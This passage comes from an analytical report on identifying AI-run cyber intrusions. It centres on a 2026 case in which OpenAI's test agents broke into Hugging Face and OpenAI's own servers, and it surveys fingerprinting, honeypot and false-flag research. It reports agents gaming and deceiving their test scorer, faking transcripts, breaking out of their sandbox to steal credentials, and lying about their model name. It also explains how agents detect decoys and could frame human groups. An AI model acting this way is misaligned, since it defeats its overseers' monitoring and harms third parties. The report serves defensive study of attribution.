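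The July 16 disclosure did not immediately lead OpenAI to suspect its own models either. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data.

### How the two investigations met

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the identities and permissions of its package server. Responders connected the requests to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, but they still saw no link to Hugging Face.

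During this investigation they identified the storage account at Organization 1 and preserved its files. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. It also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package server. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarizes the sequence that OpenAI presented at the Black Hat security conference, in which OpenAI realized during this exchange that the two incidents were one.

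The matches were not equally strong evidence. Agents had collected many credentials that users had accidentally left on the public internet, and if the two matching credentials were among these, an unrelated intruder could have had them too. OpenAI writes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The storage account was better evidence, because two unrelated intruders would rarely keep their files in the same stranger's account, although its password had also leaked. The hostname named OpenAI directly, but by itself it was also consistent with OpenAI being another victim of the same attacker, and agents had in fact broken into that server.

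The three together were unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI could also check them against its own agents' records, which no outside investigator had.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) published a statement that named GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other model as "even more capable". It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI relied on what Hugging Face told it on July 20 to link the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.

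| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about network scanning at OpenAI, June 27 | Match between the investigations, July 20 | 23 days |
| First outside website reached, July 8 | Match | 12 days |
| First internal data taken from Hugging Face, July 11 | Match | 9 days |
| Last recorded action, July 13 | Match | 7 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | Match | 4 days |
| Alert at OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 UTC | Match | 12 to 36 hours |
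| Match, July 20 | OpenAI's public statement, July 21 | 1 day |

Attribution took seven to nine days, depending on whether Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on July 13 or as early as July 11. The public learned the source a day later. Most of the delay came before OpenAI started looking. Once its responders were investigating the right agents, they took at most a day and a half to connect them to the intrusion.

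### The dispute over the timeline

Reuters reported on July 25 that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three others told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

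OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, confirms the main point but dates the first contact to July 17. Willison's summary lists it under July 16. The two versions are compatible if Wolf and the others did not count a customer's routine question as communication about who had carried out the hack. They may also differ by a day on when the first clues were found. Two of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI staff spotted them in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, but Reuters could not find out what had made them look. According to OpenAI, it was the alert on July 19.

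No outside body has fully checked the account of what OpenAI knew from July 17 to July 20, so it rests mainly on OpenAI's own report and on what people told Reuters. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research worked without payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its investigation from their review, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13.

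A developer may also know that its system carried out an attack and not disclose it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had targeted a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and it did not say when it had learned of the attack. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face had already published its own account and called the police, so staying silent would have been harder.

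### Whom the agents were trying to deceive

The agents concealed some things, mostly from the automatic scorer that graded their test. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the reasoning the investigators read, the most common motive for joining was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing resources to share.

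The agents had read that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, and they put great effort into making their work look honest. They learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The investigators found this in more than 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the cases they saw were all easily noticed tests. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to someone's code under a misleading description.

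The agents were careless toward Hugging Face and often left behind the keys to files they had encrypted. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is based on more than 500 items that the agents left in public repositories.

Some of what they left was misleading, though. Bits of code from the security test were scattered through Hugging Face's systems and looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team could not always tell them from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure to be safe. In its disclosure, Hugging Face wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies an intention to mislead. But in an article for the security training institute SANS, Rob Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem on the incident, describes an adversary that fabricates large amounts of evidence "without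 meaning to".

No evidence so far shows that the agents tried to make anyone else look guilty. They planted no known signs of a Russian or Chinese group, and a false trail would have done little for agents trying to get a better test score. The case therefore cannot show how well an AI system could carry out a false flag, or how long it could stay anonymous if it tried. It does show that a noisy intruder that left its logs and keys exposed could go unidentified for a week while two capable companies were each investigating part of its activity.

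### What identification changed

Hugging Face was able to defend itself without knowing the source. By July 16 it had closed the holes, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When the source was later identified, it learned that the attacker was not a criminal or a spy. Delangue wrote that the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work.

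The delay mattered more at OpenAI, where the tests kept running for six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On July 19, agents using another internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders began to halt the runs five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's credentials and took control of a machine underneath the package server. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them solved its assigned test problem in the intended way.

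OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on July 20 and cut most of the test environment's network access. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model involved and models derived from it.

Two weeks earlier, after the package server failed, OpenAI had repaired it and resumed testing within two days. The contrast suggests that the discovery of an outside victim led OpenAI to shut the model down. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had also penetrated OpenAI's own systems much further by July 19, and the first runs stopped before anyone had made the connection to Hugging Face. But the research model had kept running as long as OpenAI regarded its agents' behavior as an internal problem, and identifying them as the source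 of the intrusion ended its operation within days. The last known copy still in use, a version with little traffic that the first sweep had missed, ran until July 29.

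## Whether investigators can tell that an intruder is a machine

Hugging Face worked out within days that an AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system ran on or whether anybody had directed it. Each question needs its own evidence. The pace and order of an intruder's actions can show that the operator is a machine. Wording and small technical habits can point to a particular model and harness. A person who directs the machine may leave no trace in the victim's network.

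Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list six questions that are hard to answer with current defenses. The first is "What activity is agentic, and what activity is human-directed?" The two categories can overlap, because an agent can follow a person's orders, as agents did in most of the campaigns that security companies described in 2026.

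### Signs of a machine

Speed is the most obvious sign that an intruder is a machine. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe an attacker whose AI agents broke into a company's network within hours. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) puts the time at under ten hours, compared with about two weeks for a human red team (testers who imitate attackers). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes another case, in which an attacker seeking money used several agents at once.

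Attackers have used fast automated scripts for decades, so speed alone does not show that an intruder is an AI agent. The security company LimaCharlie describes agents as faster than a person but slower than a script, with irregular pauses and a change of approach when something fails. A script that fails on one target usually tries the same thing on the next.

This mixture of speed and judgment is good evidence, but a single victim may not see enough of it. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of one agent's session from May 7, 2026. The agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, looked for vulnerable copies of the program Langflow. It found 84 installations, failed to get into any, and judged the product not worth more effort. It then compared ten families of software, chose n8n, and started again. The decision to switch is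 the part of the session that looks least like a script. But the agent made it between one set of targets and the next, so the owner of an n8n server would have seen only a version check and perhaps a request for a web form.

Working without rest is weaker evidence. An agent does not sleep, but neither does a script, and a human team can work in shifts.

A person can ask a chatbot for a program and run it by hand, so AI-generated text, such as code comments, does not show that a model carried out the intrusion. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two vulnerabilities on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The evidence is stronger when malware contacts a model during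 the attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, which Google documented in 2025 and which instructed the Gemini model to rewrite the malware's whole source code every hour. A victim that logs outgoing traffic might notice those requests, unless its own staff use the same service all day.

Models also invent results, so an intruder that keeps trying to use an account that never existed may be an AI agent acting on a result it made up. This sign is becoming less useful and now mostly identifies weaker models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Reports of invented vulnerabilities swamped bug bounty programs in 2025, but by 2026 curl was receiving more reports of confirmed vulnerabilities than it had before AI.

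On websites, investigators can also look at how a visitor types and scrolls. *FP-Agent* found that these patterns distinguish AI browsing agents from people and from each other, while the technical details a browser sends about itself do so poorly. Investigators can't measure scrolling when an intruder uses a command line.

### Decoys and false alarms

A honeypot is a decoy computer that no legitimate user has a reason to visit. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put one online that looked vulnerable, at ten internet addresses in several countries. It contained a prompt injection, text planted for a language model to read and treat as an instruction. They counted visitors that reacted to this text as potential AI agents, and as confirmed agents if the timing of their replies also fitted a machine.

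Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded six potential agents in 813,202 attempts in an early tally. The latest count on the project's public page, which runs into December 2025, lists 14 potential and three confirmed agents in 16,629,593 attempts, or about one potential agent in 1.2 million. The 14 came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 operators.

The count ends before the campaigns of 2026, and newer models are warier of planted instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues later tested this in *Say Shibboleth* (2026). In 30 runs with five models, a prompt injection asked the attacking agent to report which model it was. No agent gave its own name, but the agents sent 27 replies of other kinds, so the injection could still have exposed them as machines. In the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, every agent recognized the injection during the attack,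 and 12 went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap. An agent with orders to stay hidden could take the injection as a warning and leave.

When agents are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Take an invented example in which a company records 10,000 sessions and agents run 1 percent of them. Its detector catches 95 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It therefore finds 95 of the 100 agents and also flags 198 of the 9,900 other sessions. The share of correct alarms is

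P(agent | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%.

About a third of the alarms are correct. To raise that to 90 percent without catching fewer agents, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. If agents were as rare as potential agents were in the Palisade honeypot, about one in 25,000 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Each alarm in the example multiplies the odds that the intruder is an agent by 95/2, or 47.5, so two independent alarms would raise the probability to about 96 percent. Two measures of speed are not independent, though, because a fast script would trigger both.

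The problem is smaller after a serious break-in because investigators are examining one intruder rather than thousands of sessions, they can read the logs by hand, and AI agents probably account for a larger share of such break-ins than of all internet traffic.

### Identifying the model and the harness

Most fingerprinting experiments assume that the intruder is an agent. Pasquini and colleagues describe *Trace*, by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), which identifies a model from the commands it types on a honeypot. It identified the correct model family in 98 percent of sessions. The test covered seven models, one per family, all given the same task in a single scenario resembling a hacking contest.

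In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 models by the actions their agents took on a page in a web browser. The classifiers scored up to 96 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong identifications. A classifier trained on one harness did not work on another. The test did not include human visitors or other bots.

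*Say Shibboleth* comes closer to the position of a victim, who sees requests arriving but cannot question the model. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that hold something an intruder wants, such as login keys, and release it only after the intruder has supplied revealing information. They measure how revealing an input field g is by

δ(g) = E[TV(P_c, P_c′)],

where P_c is the range of entries, with their probabilities, that an agent with model and harness c would make in the field. TV, the total variation distance, measures how little two such distributions overlap, and E is the average over pairs of different agents. The result is 0 if all agents fill in the field alike and 1 if their entries never overlap. Loading a home page reveals almost nothing, while a written explanation of a maintenance job can reveal a lot.

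One decoy was a server for managing equipment at electrical substations. To open a session, the agent had to name the model it was running on, in a field that looked like a normal part of the connection protocol. To get the keys, it then had to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.

The agents often gave several names. One agent running Grok-4.6 made 123 connection attempts under 69 names and used its true name once. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point called themselves a retired version of Claude. An investigator who believed the first name in the log would have been right in 76 percent of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues discarded placeholders and retired models and took the first name left, they were right in 89 percent of runs.

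If no usable name remained, they turned to the writing. They counted short sequences of two to five characters, gave less weight to common ones, and averaged the counts into a fingerprint f. Each known model m had a template T_m made from its earlier texts. The classifier chose the model with the highest value of

cos(f − μ, T_m − μ),

where μ is the average of the known fingerprints, so that only departures from the average count.

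The researchers tested 15 models in three popular harnesses, plus Claude Code for Claude Opus 5 only. Each run had one of seven tasks, from finding vulnerabilities to getting in unnoticed, in one of five wordings. With names and writing combined, the procedure identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs on two decoys, even when the researchers left the harness or the type of task out of the training data. Accuracy ranged from 79 percent for Hy3 to 100 percent for Grok-4.6. The set contains few of the strongest commercial models because most refused to carry out the attacks.

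Identifying the harness required other tests. Some harnesses hide passwords and keys in a server's reply before the model reads it, each in its own way. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens certain keys to their first six and last four characters, so an agent that tries to log in with a key shortened this way reveals its harness. To test for such differences, one decoy leaked three credentials in different formats. It also left one request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waited before timing out, and recorded whether several requests arrived together or one after another.

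Pasquini and colleagues' rules identified the right harness among four in 92 percent of runs. They had written the rules beforehand from the source code of about twenty harnesses, so the rules were not fitted to the results. In 44 percent of runs, the evidence was strict enough to settle which harness was in use, and it was never wrong. Most of the other correct answers relied on behavior that the model could also have produced by itself, such as setting a time limit. The rules also assume default settings, which an attacker can change.

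### Agents that give a false name

Pasquini and colleagues then instructed six of the models never to reveal their names and to give a particular false one if asked. The agents complied in 92 percent of the runs.

| Evidence used | 15 models, substation decoy | 15 models, change-desk decoy | Six models, change-desk decoy, no instruction to lie | The same six, told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% | 95% | 8% |
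| Writing style | 45% | 54% | 81% | 77% |
| Both | 91% | 92% | 100% | 8% |
| Both, accepting only names of models with a template | not tested | not tested | 100% | 79% |

The headline accuracy therefore depends mainly on agents that name themselves. Attribution by writing style alone was correct only about half the time with 15 candidates, far better than the 7 percent expected from guessing but not accurate enough to support an accusation. On the substation decoy, accuracy fell to 36 percent for tasks missing from the training data.

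The 77 percent for lying agents is less encouraging than it looks. These six models were easier to tell apart by style than the full set, as their 81 percent without the instruction to lie shows, and the classifier had already seen the task and the harnesses. The agents were also told to lie only about their names, not to change how they write, and no second model rewrote their text.

The repair in the last row of the table also has a gap. It rejects a declared name if the investigators have no template for that model. It worked because all three false names belonged to models outside the set of 15. An agent that claimed to be one of the other 14 would have passed.

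### Why closed-set accuracy overstates field performance

In a closed-set test, the right answer is always on the list of candidate models, but an investigator may face a model that isn't listed. If 30 percent of attackers used unlisted models, a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time on listed models would be right in at most 63 percent of all cases (0.7 × 0.9). It would also misidentify every unlisted model, because it can only output names on the list.

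Adding a model to Pasquini and colleagues' style classifier takes only a few sample texts and no retraining, but until someone adds it, the classifier picks the nearest known model. An agent's declared name can point to a model that the classifier doesn't know. In a first small trial on the internet, one of the researchers' decoys caught an agent that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which they had tested.

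Fingerprinting requires samples from the model, and this limit matters most for the AI systems that takeover arguments are about. In July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI had samples of the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so investigators using a library of fingerprints would have matched it to some other model. A copy that has altered itself might be equally hard to match.

Each agent in the experiments also used one model for the whole session, while real attackers mix models. A fingerprint averaged from the writing of two models may fit neither. Sessions can be too short for a reliable fingerprint, and three of the failures in the harness test came from runs of only four to six requests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect fingerprints to go out of date as models, harnesses and tools change.

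Decoys work only on intruders who interact with them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rouxii, an AI hacking agent, recognized common honeypots 19 percent of the time at first and 97 percent of the time after its prompt listed what to look for.

### Campaigns that investigators recognized in 2026

The session that Unit 42 recovered came from a campaign it described in July. The attacker ran DeepSeek in the Hermes Agent harness and gave it orders through Telegram. The attacker was careful in some ways, and emptied folders of attack programs after use and turned off another AI tool's logs. But in response to a Telegram command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed the keys, target lists, command history and the agent's own session logs. Unit 42 concludes that working by hand would not have produced this evidence.

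The files led investigators to a person as well as a model. Unit 42 linked the aliases "knaithe" and "KnYuan" to a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, China, who maintained a public GitHub project that collects news of vulnerabilities. None of the agent's autonomous attacks fully compromised a target, but the attacker manually extracted data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

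In October, Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) described a criminal who had bypassed models' safety controls to steal credentials, copy databases and plan telephone fraud. DeepSeek and Hermes Agent appear in this case too. Anyone can use them, so even identifying the model and harness with certainty would not show whether one person was behind both campaigns.

The same is true of Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) found that attackers had used it to break into organizations in those sectors. A few days later, Google reported that Cairn had been used in an intrusion at an American aerospace organization, and that PentAGI, another such tool, had been used to scan organizations across Asia.

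On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed its main finding, a system Google named exploit_agent. Several agents, running on both commercial and local models, compare widely used software before and after a security update. They infer which vulnerability the update fixed, write a program to exploit it, and run that program against computers that don't yet have the update. Otto reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack in which AI carried out the entire intrusion with no person involved.

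Google attributes exploit_agent to Russian-speaking hackers because its code contains Russian comments, but names no group or state. A model may have written the comments, so they are weak evidence of the tool's origin. But one comment is an instruction to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation" in a configuration file and not in a chat, which suggests that the tool had a human user. The stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many attacks had succeeded.

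Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on November 4, describes a single operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. The campaign breached universities and emergency services and took medical data. Commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to attack, so the operator switched to locally run models that had been modified not to refuse. These were weaker and made many mistakes. They invented results and skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope.

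### How much depended on exposed files

Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server that also held data from its victims. Unit 42 had the attacker's home directory. Acronis could examine the BOSSAI operator's entire environment. In all three cases, investigators learned about the models and harnesses by reading the attackers' files rather than inferring them from traces on victims' systems.

Investigators can also recognize an AI intruder without the attacker's files. Hugging Face did so partly from activity on its own systems, and Anthropic discovered the Chinese campaign known as GTG-1002 because it provided the AI model the attackers used. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents in several campaigns used standard tools but still left distinct traces. The most detailed accounts, however, come from cases in which attackers exposed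 their own files.

Published cases overrepresent attackers who left files open or acted conspicuously, and we cannot tell from them how many other cases there were. An agent that worked slowly and cleaned up after itself might go unnoticed, or investigators might attribute the intrusion to a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to keep their activity below the level that triggers alarms and to blend in with the legitimate agents that companies now use to run their computers. The tools that Google described sacrifice stealth for speed, which suits criminals who want to attack before their targets install an update. A system with months to spare could work more slowly to avoid detection.

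The experiments provide little evidence about such a system. Agents in one of the seven tasks in *Say Shibboleth* had instructions to avoid noisy methods and clean up afterwards, but the decoys recorded everything they did. The test shows that investigators may be able to identify a quiet agent once they are watching it, but not whether an ordinary company would notice it at all.

### Whether a person is directing the machine

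Investigators can find evidence that a person is directing an intrusion, such as the Telegram orders in the July campaign, but they have no comparable evidence to show that nobody is. A long run without any sign of human intervention doesn't settle the question, because people now arrange such runs on purpose. Unit 42 could recover no human input after the first task in the May session, and the BOSSAI operator had told the agents not to bother him or her. A victim who saw hours of uninterrupted machine activity in either campaign might have wrongly concluded that nobody was in charge.

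In terms of odds, the ratio

P(no intervention visible | a person set the task and left) / P(no intervention visible | nobody ordered the attack)

is close to one. The victim receives only the requests that the agent sends, and a model can send the same requests in both situations. Strange targets do not settle it either, because agents with a human director also drift from their task, as the BOSSAI agents did. Even a written order may come from a machine, since one agent can give instructions to others.

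No published classifier has tried to distinguish attacks that somebody ordered from attacks that nobody ordered. In the *Say Shibboleth* experiments, a researcher gave every agent its task, so there were no undirected attacks for comparison. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is one of very few known examples of an attack that nobody ordered. A complete record of what the model had received could show whether anybody asked for an attack, but nobody except whoever ran the model would have that record, and even they might not.

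An AI system acting alone may not need to pass for a human hacker, because investigators who recognize it as a machine may still assume it is somebody's tool. After the campaigns of 2026, they would expect a human operator and would spend their time looking for a person who does not exist.

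## How an AI-run intrusion could be blamed on a human group

Investigators who look for a human group behind an AI-run intrusion may well settle on one, even if no human was involved. The intruder may plant evidence to incriminate somebody else, which makes the operation a false flag. Even without planted evidence, investigators may blame a human group because they never consider that no human ordered the attack.

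To carry out a false flag, an AI system has to set out to get someone else blamed, choose a believable suspect and get the details right. It doesn't have to do any of this if investigators mistakenly blame a human group by default, so even agents as careless as those that attacked Hugging Face could benefit.

### Forged and borrowed evidence in three human operations

On the evening of April 8, 2015, hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate took the French television network TV5Monde off the air. The German broadcaster DW's *French TV channel hit by hackers claiming 'IS' ties* reports that they posted threats on the network's website in French, English and Arabic. On its Facebook page, they posted what they said were identity cards and CVs of relatives of French soldiers fighting the Islamic State. Their claimed link to the Islamic State was easy to believe because gunmen had attacked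 the Paris office of the magazine Charlie Hebdo three months earlier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*, French authorities believed terrorists were responsible.

The public part of the deception was little more than a name and some posts from hijacked accounts. By June 10, French investigators suspected the Russian group APT28, a judicial source told the magazine L'Express, according to DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015). They had found malware associated with that group in the network. The malware alone did not rule out that two unrelated intruders had been inside at the same time, or that APT28 had passed information to somebody else. But the website on which the supposed jihadists published stolen data ran on a server that APT28 had used before, which made a coincidence much less likely. Ten years after the attack, the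 French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It is still unclear why Russia would have posed as the Islamic State.

The malware used to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, contained forged evidence of its origin. During the opening ceremony on February 9, a program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted internet access, broadcast systems and the Games' website. Many spectators could not print their tickets and left empty seats, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’*. The component that wiped files resembled malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and one of its headers was identical to the header of a known Lazarus program. Microsoft's software tools write this header automatically. It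 lists the compilers and libraries used to build a program, so an exact match suggests that the same developers built both programs.

Kaspersky researchers say on the company's site Securelist that they found the match on February 13 and thought it "too good to be true". They compared the header with the program it supposedly described. According to the header, the developers had used an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the program referred to a component that did not exist when that version was current. It also contained startup code that only a 2010 version produces. So somebody had copied the header from Lazarus. The researchers also found another copy of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the Games' hotels, with a header that looked genuine. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

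Other analysts noticed code that resembled the work of Chinese groups. On February 14, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that such a mix of similarities might itself be a false flag. Later that month, anonymous US intelligence officials blamed the GRU in a Washington Post report. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) summarizes their account, including their claim that the hackers used North Korean internet addresses.

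Exposing the forgery did not reveal who had made it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution "an open question" and noted that the attackers' hosting company and privacy service fitted the habits of Sofacy, another name for APT28. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against officers of a different GRU unit, 74455, usually known as Sandworm. These clues had pointed to the right intelligence service but the wrong unit. On the same day, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that this unit was responsible at 95 percent or more, with high confidence, and said the unit had tried to look like North Korean and Chinese hackers.

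Turla used the real tools and servers of Iranian hackers, so it did not need to forge anything. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) ties Turla to the FSB. According to an advisory that the NSA (2019), the US signals intelligence agency, wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Turla obtained the Iranians' tools and the cryptographic keys needed to operate them, broke into their servers, and delivered its own malware to victims through an Iranian control panel. A victim's investigators could have traced the connection to a genuine Iranian server.

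The British agency had already published two advisories on Turla's use of these tools, in late 2017 and early 2018. The agencies concluded that the tools were very likely Iranian only after analyzing more victims. On some machines, a tool was first installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla connected to it afterwards. A recovered log also showed Turla checking more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor, a search the Iranians would not have needed because they would have known where they had put it.

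The NSA describes Turla's purpose as collecting intelligence and does not suggest that it wanted Iran blamed. Evidence can therefore point to the wrong country just because an intruder found someone else's tools and servers convenient. An AI system that takes over machines criminals already control could leave similarly misleading evidence without planning to.

The time it took to recognize the deception varied widely. Specialists doubted the Olympic evidence within five days, while French investigators took about two months to publicly shift their suspicion from jihadists to Russians. Almost two years passed between the first British advisory on the Iranian tools and the joint advisory. Formal accusations came much later than the first doubts, after two years and eight months in the Olympic case. Investigators eventually understood all three operations, but a successful false flag would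 be recorded as an attack by the group it framed, so these cases cannot show how often false flags succeed.

### Which evidence is cheap to fake

In late 2019, fifteen security specialists on a forensics course rated nine kinds of evidence from 1 to 5 by how hard each would be to fake consistently. They based their ratings on five known hacking campaigns and considered how much labor and special knowledge a forger would need, and how easily defenders would notice. They gave 4.6 and 4.4 to two kinds of evidence about outside infrastructure, such as domains and rented servers, and 4.2 to tradecraft. They rated malware and other tools as less trustworthy because attackers can buy, rent or copy them. They trusted traces on dark-web markets least, since anybody there can pose as somebody else.

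TV5Monde fits this ranking well, because the false evidence was a name that anyone could have used and the evidence that contradicted it was a server. Turla fits badly, because it acquired the most trusted kind of evidence by breaking into another group's servers. The ratings are also fifteen people's opinions about five campaigns, and nobody tested them against actual forgeries.

An AI system could reduce two of the difficulties that the specialists considered, the labor and the special knowledge required. Planting one false clue is not difficult, but keeping a long operation free of contradictions takes patience that a hurried team may not have. Olympic Destroyer's forged header failed because it contradicted the rest of the program. A system that relies on public reports still cannot know what investigators have kept private about a group. People face the same obstacle, and more labor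 does not remove it.

### One AI model in the roles of five groups

The specialists rated tradecraft as hard to fake because it reflects how a group has learned to work. The experiment by Balassone and colleagues challenges that reasoning. They had Claude Opus 4.6 play five known hacking groups: APT28, APT29, APT44 (Sandworm), the Chinese group APT41, and Lazarus. In each role, the model attacked two test networks. One imitated a company with about 20 computers, most of which an intruder could reach once inside. The other had about 15 computers, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency with separate firewalls.

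An AI defender was active in every run. It was another copy of Opus 4.6 in half of the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of five roles, two networks and two defenders once. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attacker started, and the contest then lasted about five and a half hours.

The outcome depended on which network was attacked. In all ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over between 2 and 12 computers. On the divided network, the attacks failed or stalled, except for one in which the attacker reached two computers after the defender's session had ended. Neither the role nor the defender changed this pattern.

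Balassone and colleagues then listed the techniques the model had used on the company network. They counted how many appeared in MITRE's public profile of the group it was playing, including techniques that the group's known software uses. Each row below combines two runs.

| Role | Techniques observed | Of these, in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
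| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

They conclude that individuals can now act like a state's hackers and that false flags have become "trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model. In their title, they announce the collapse of attribution based on tradecraft.

The figures don't support a conclusion that strong, partly because the profiles served as both instructions and scoring key. To mislead an investigator, the evidence must also fit the assigned group better than it fits others, and Balassone and colleagues do not report how well each role matched the other four profiles. In a hypothetical case, an agent playing Lazarus uses 40 techniques, of which 24 appear in the Lazarus profile and 22 in APT28's. It would score 60 percent as Lazarus and 55 percent as APT28, so an analyst would have almost no reason to prefer either name.

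Their own list of observed techniques suggests considerable overlap. For each of three roles, they present one late-stage technique as characteristic. APT28's is logging in with a stolen password hash, but the agents playing APT41, APT44 and Lazarus also did this. APT29's is copying password data from a central server by imitating another such server, but the APT44 agent did this too. APT41's is tampering with the software that checks logins, which an APT28 agent also did.

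No analyst judged the evidence without knowing which group the agents were imitating. The same language model drafted the list of techniques from the logs, and a human supervisor checked it. A blind test would mix the agents' logs with those of real intrusions and ask experienced investigators to name the groups. Such investigators would expect these groups to use custom malware, encrypted command channels and methods of destroying forensic evidence, but the agents used none of these in any role. APT29 is known for staying quiet, yet repeated login attempts exposed the agent imitating it. In three of the ten successful runs, though, the defender never noticed the attacker.

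Seven of the paper's eleven authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agents' harness and the alias2-mini model. Another works at the company that provided the test networks. The paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics sells security AI and stands to gain if people accept the broader claim, though this does not make the counts wrong. In a preliminary trial with a different harness, the model produced recognizable versions of APT28 and APT29, with shares in the same range. That harness's developers are also among the paper's authors, so no outside group has repeated the result. The experiment also covers only one attacking model and five of the more than 140 groups in MITRE's catalog.

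### Resembling one group or resembling each other

Balassone and colleagues say that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the groups they were playing. This seems to conflict with their other claim, that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" because all the agents behave alike.

Part of the conflict comes from measuring resemblance in two ways. If O is the set of techniques an agent used and G is the set in the group's profile, then

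precision = |O ∩ G| / |O|

coverage = |O ∩ G| / |G|

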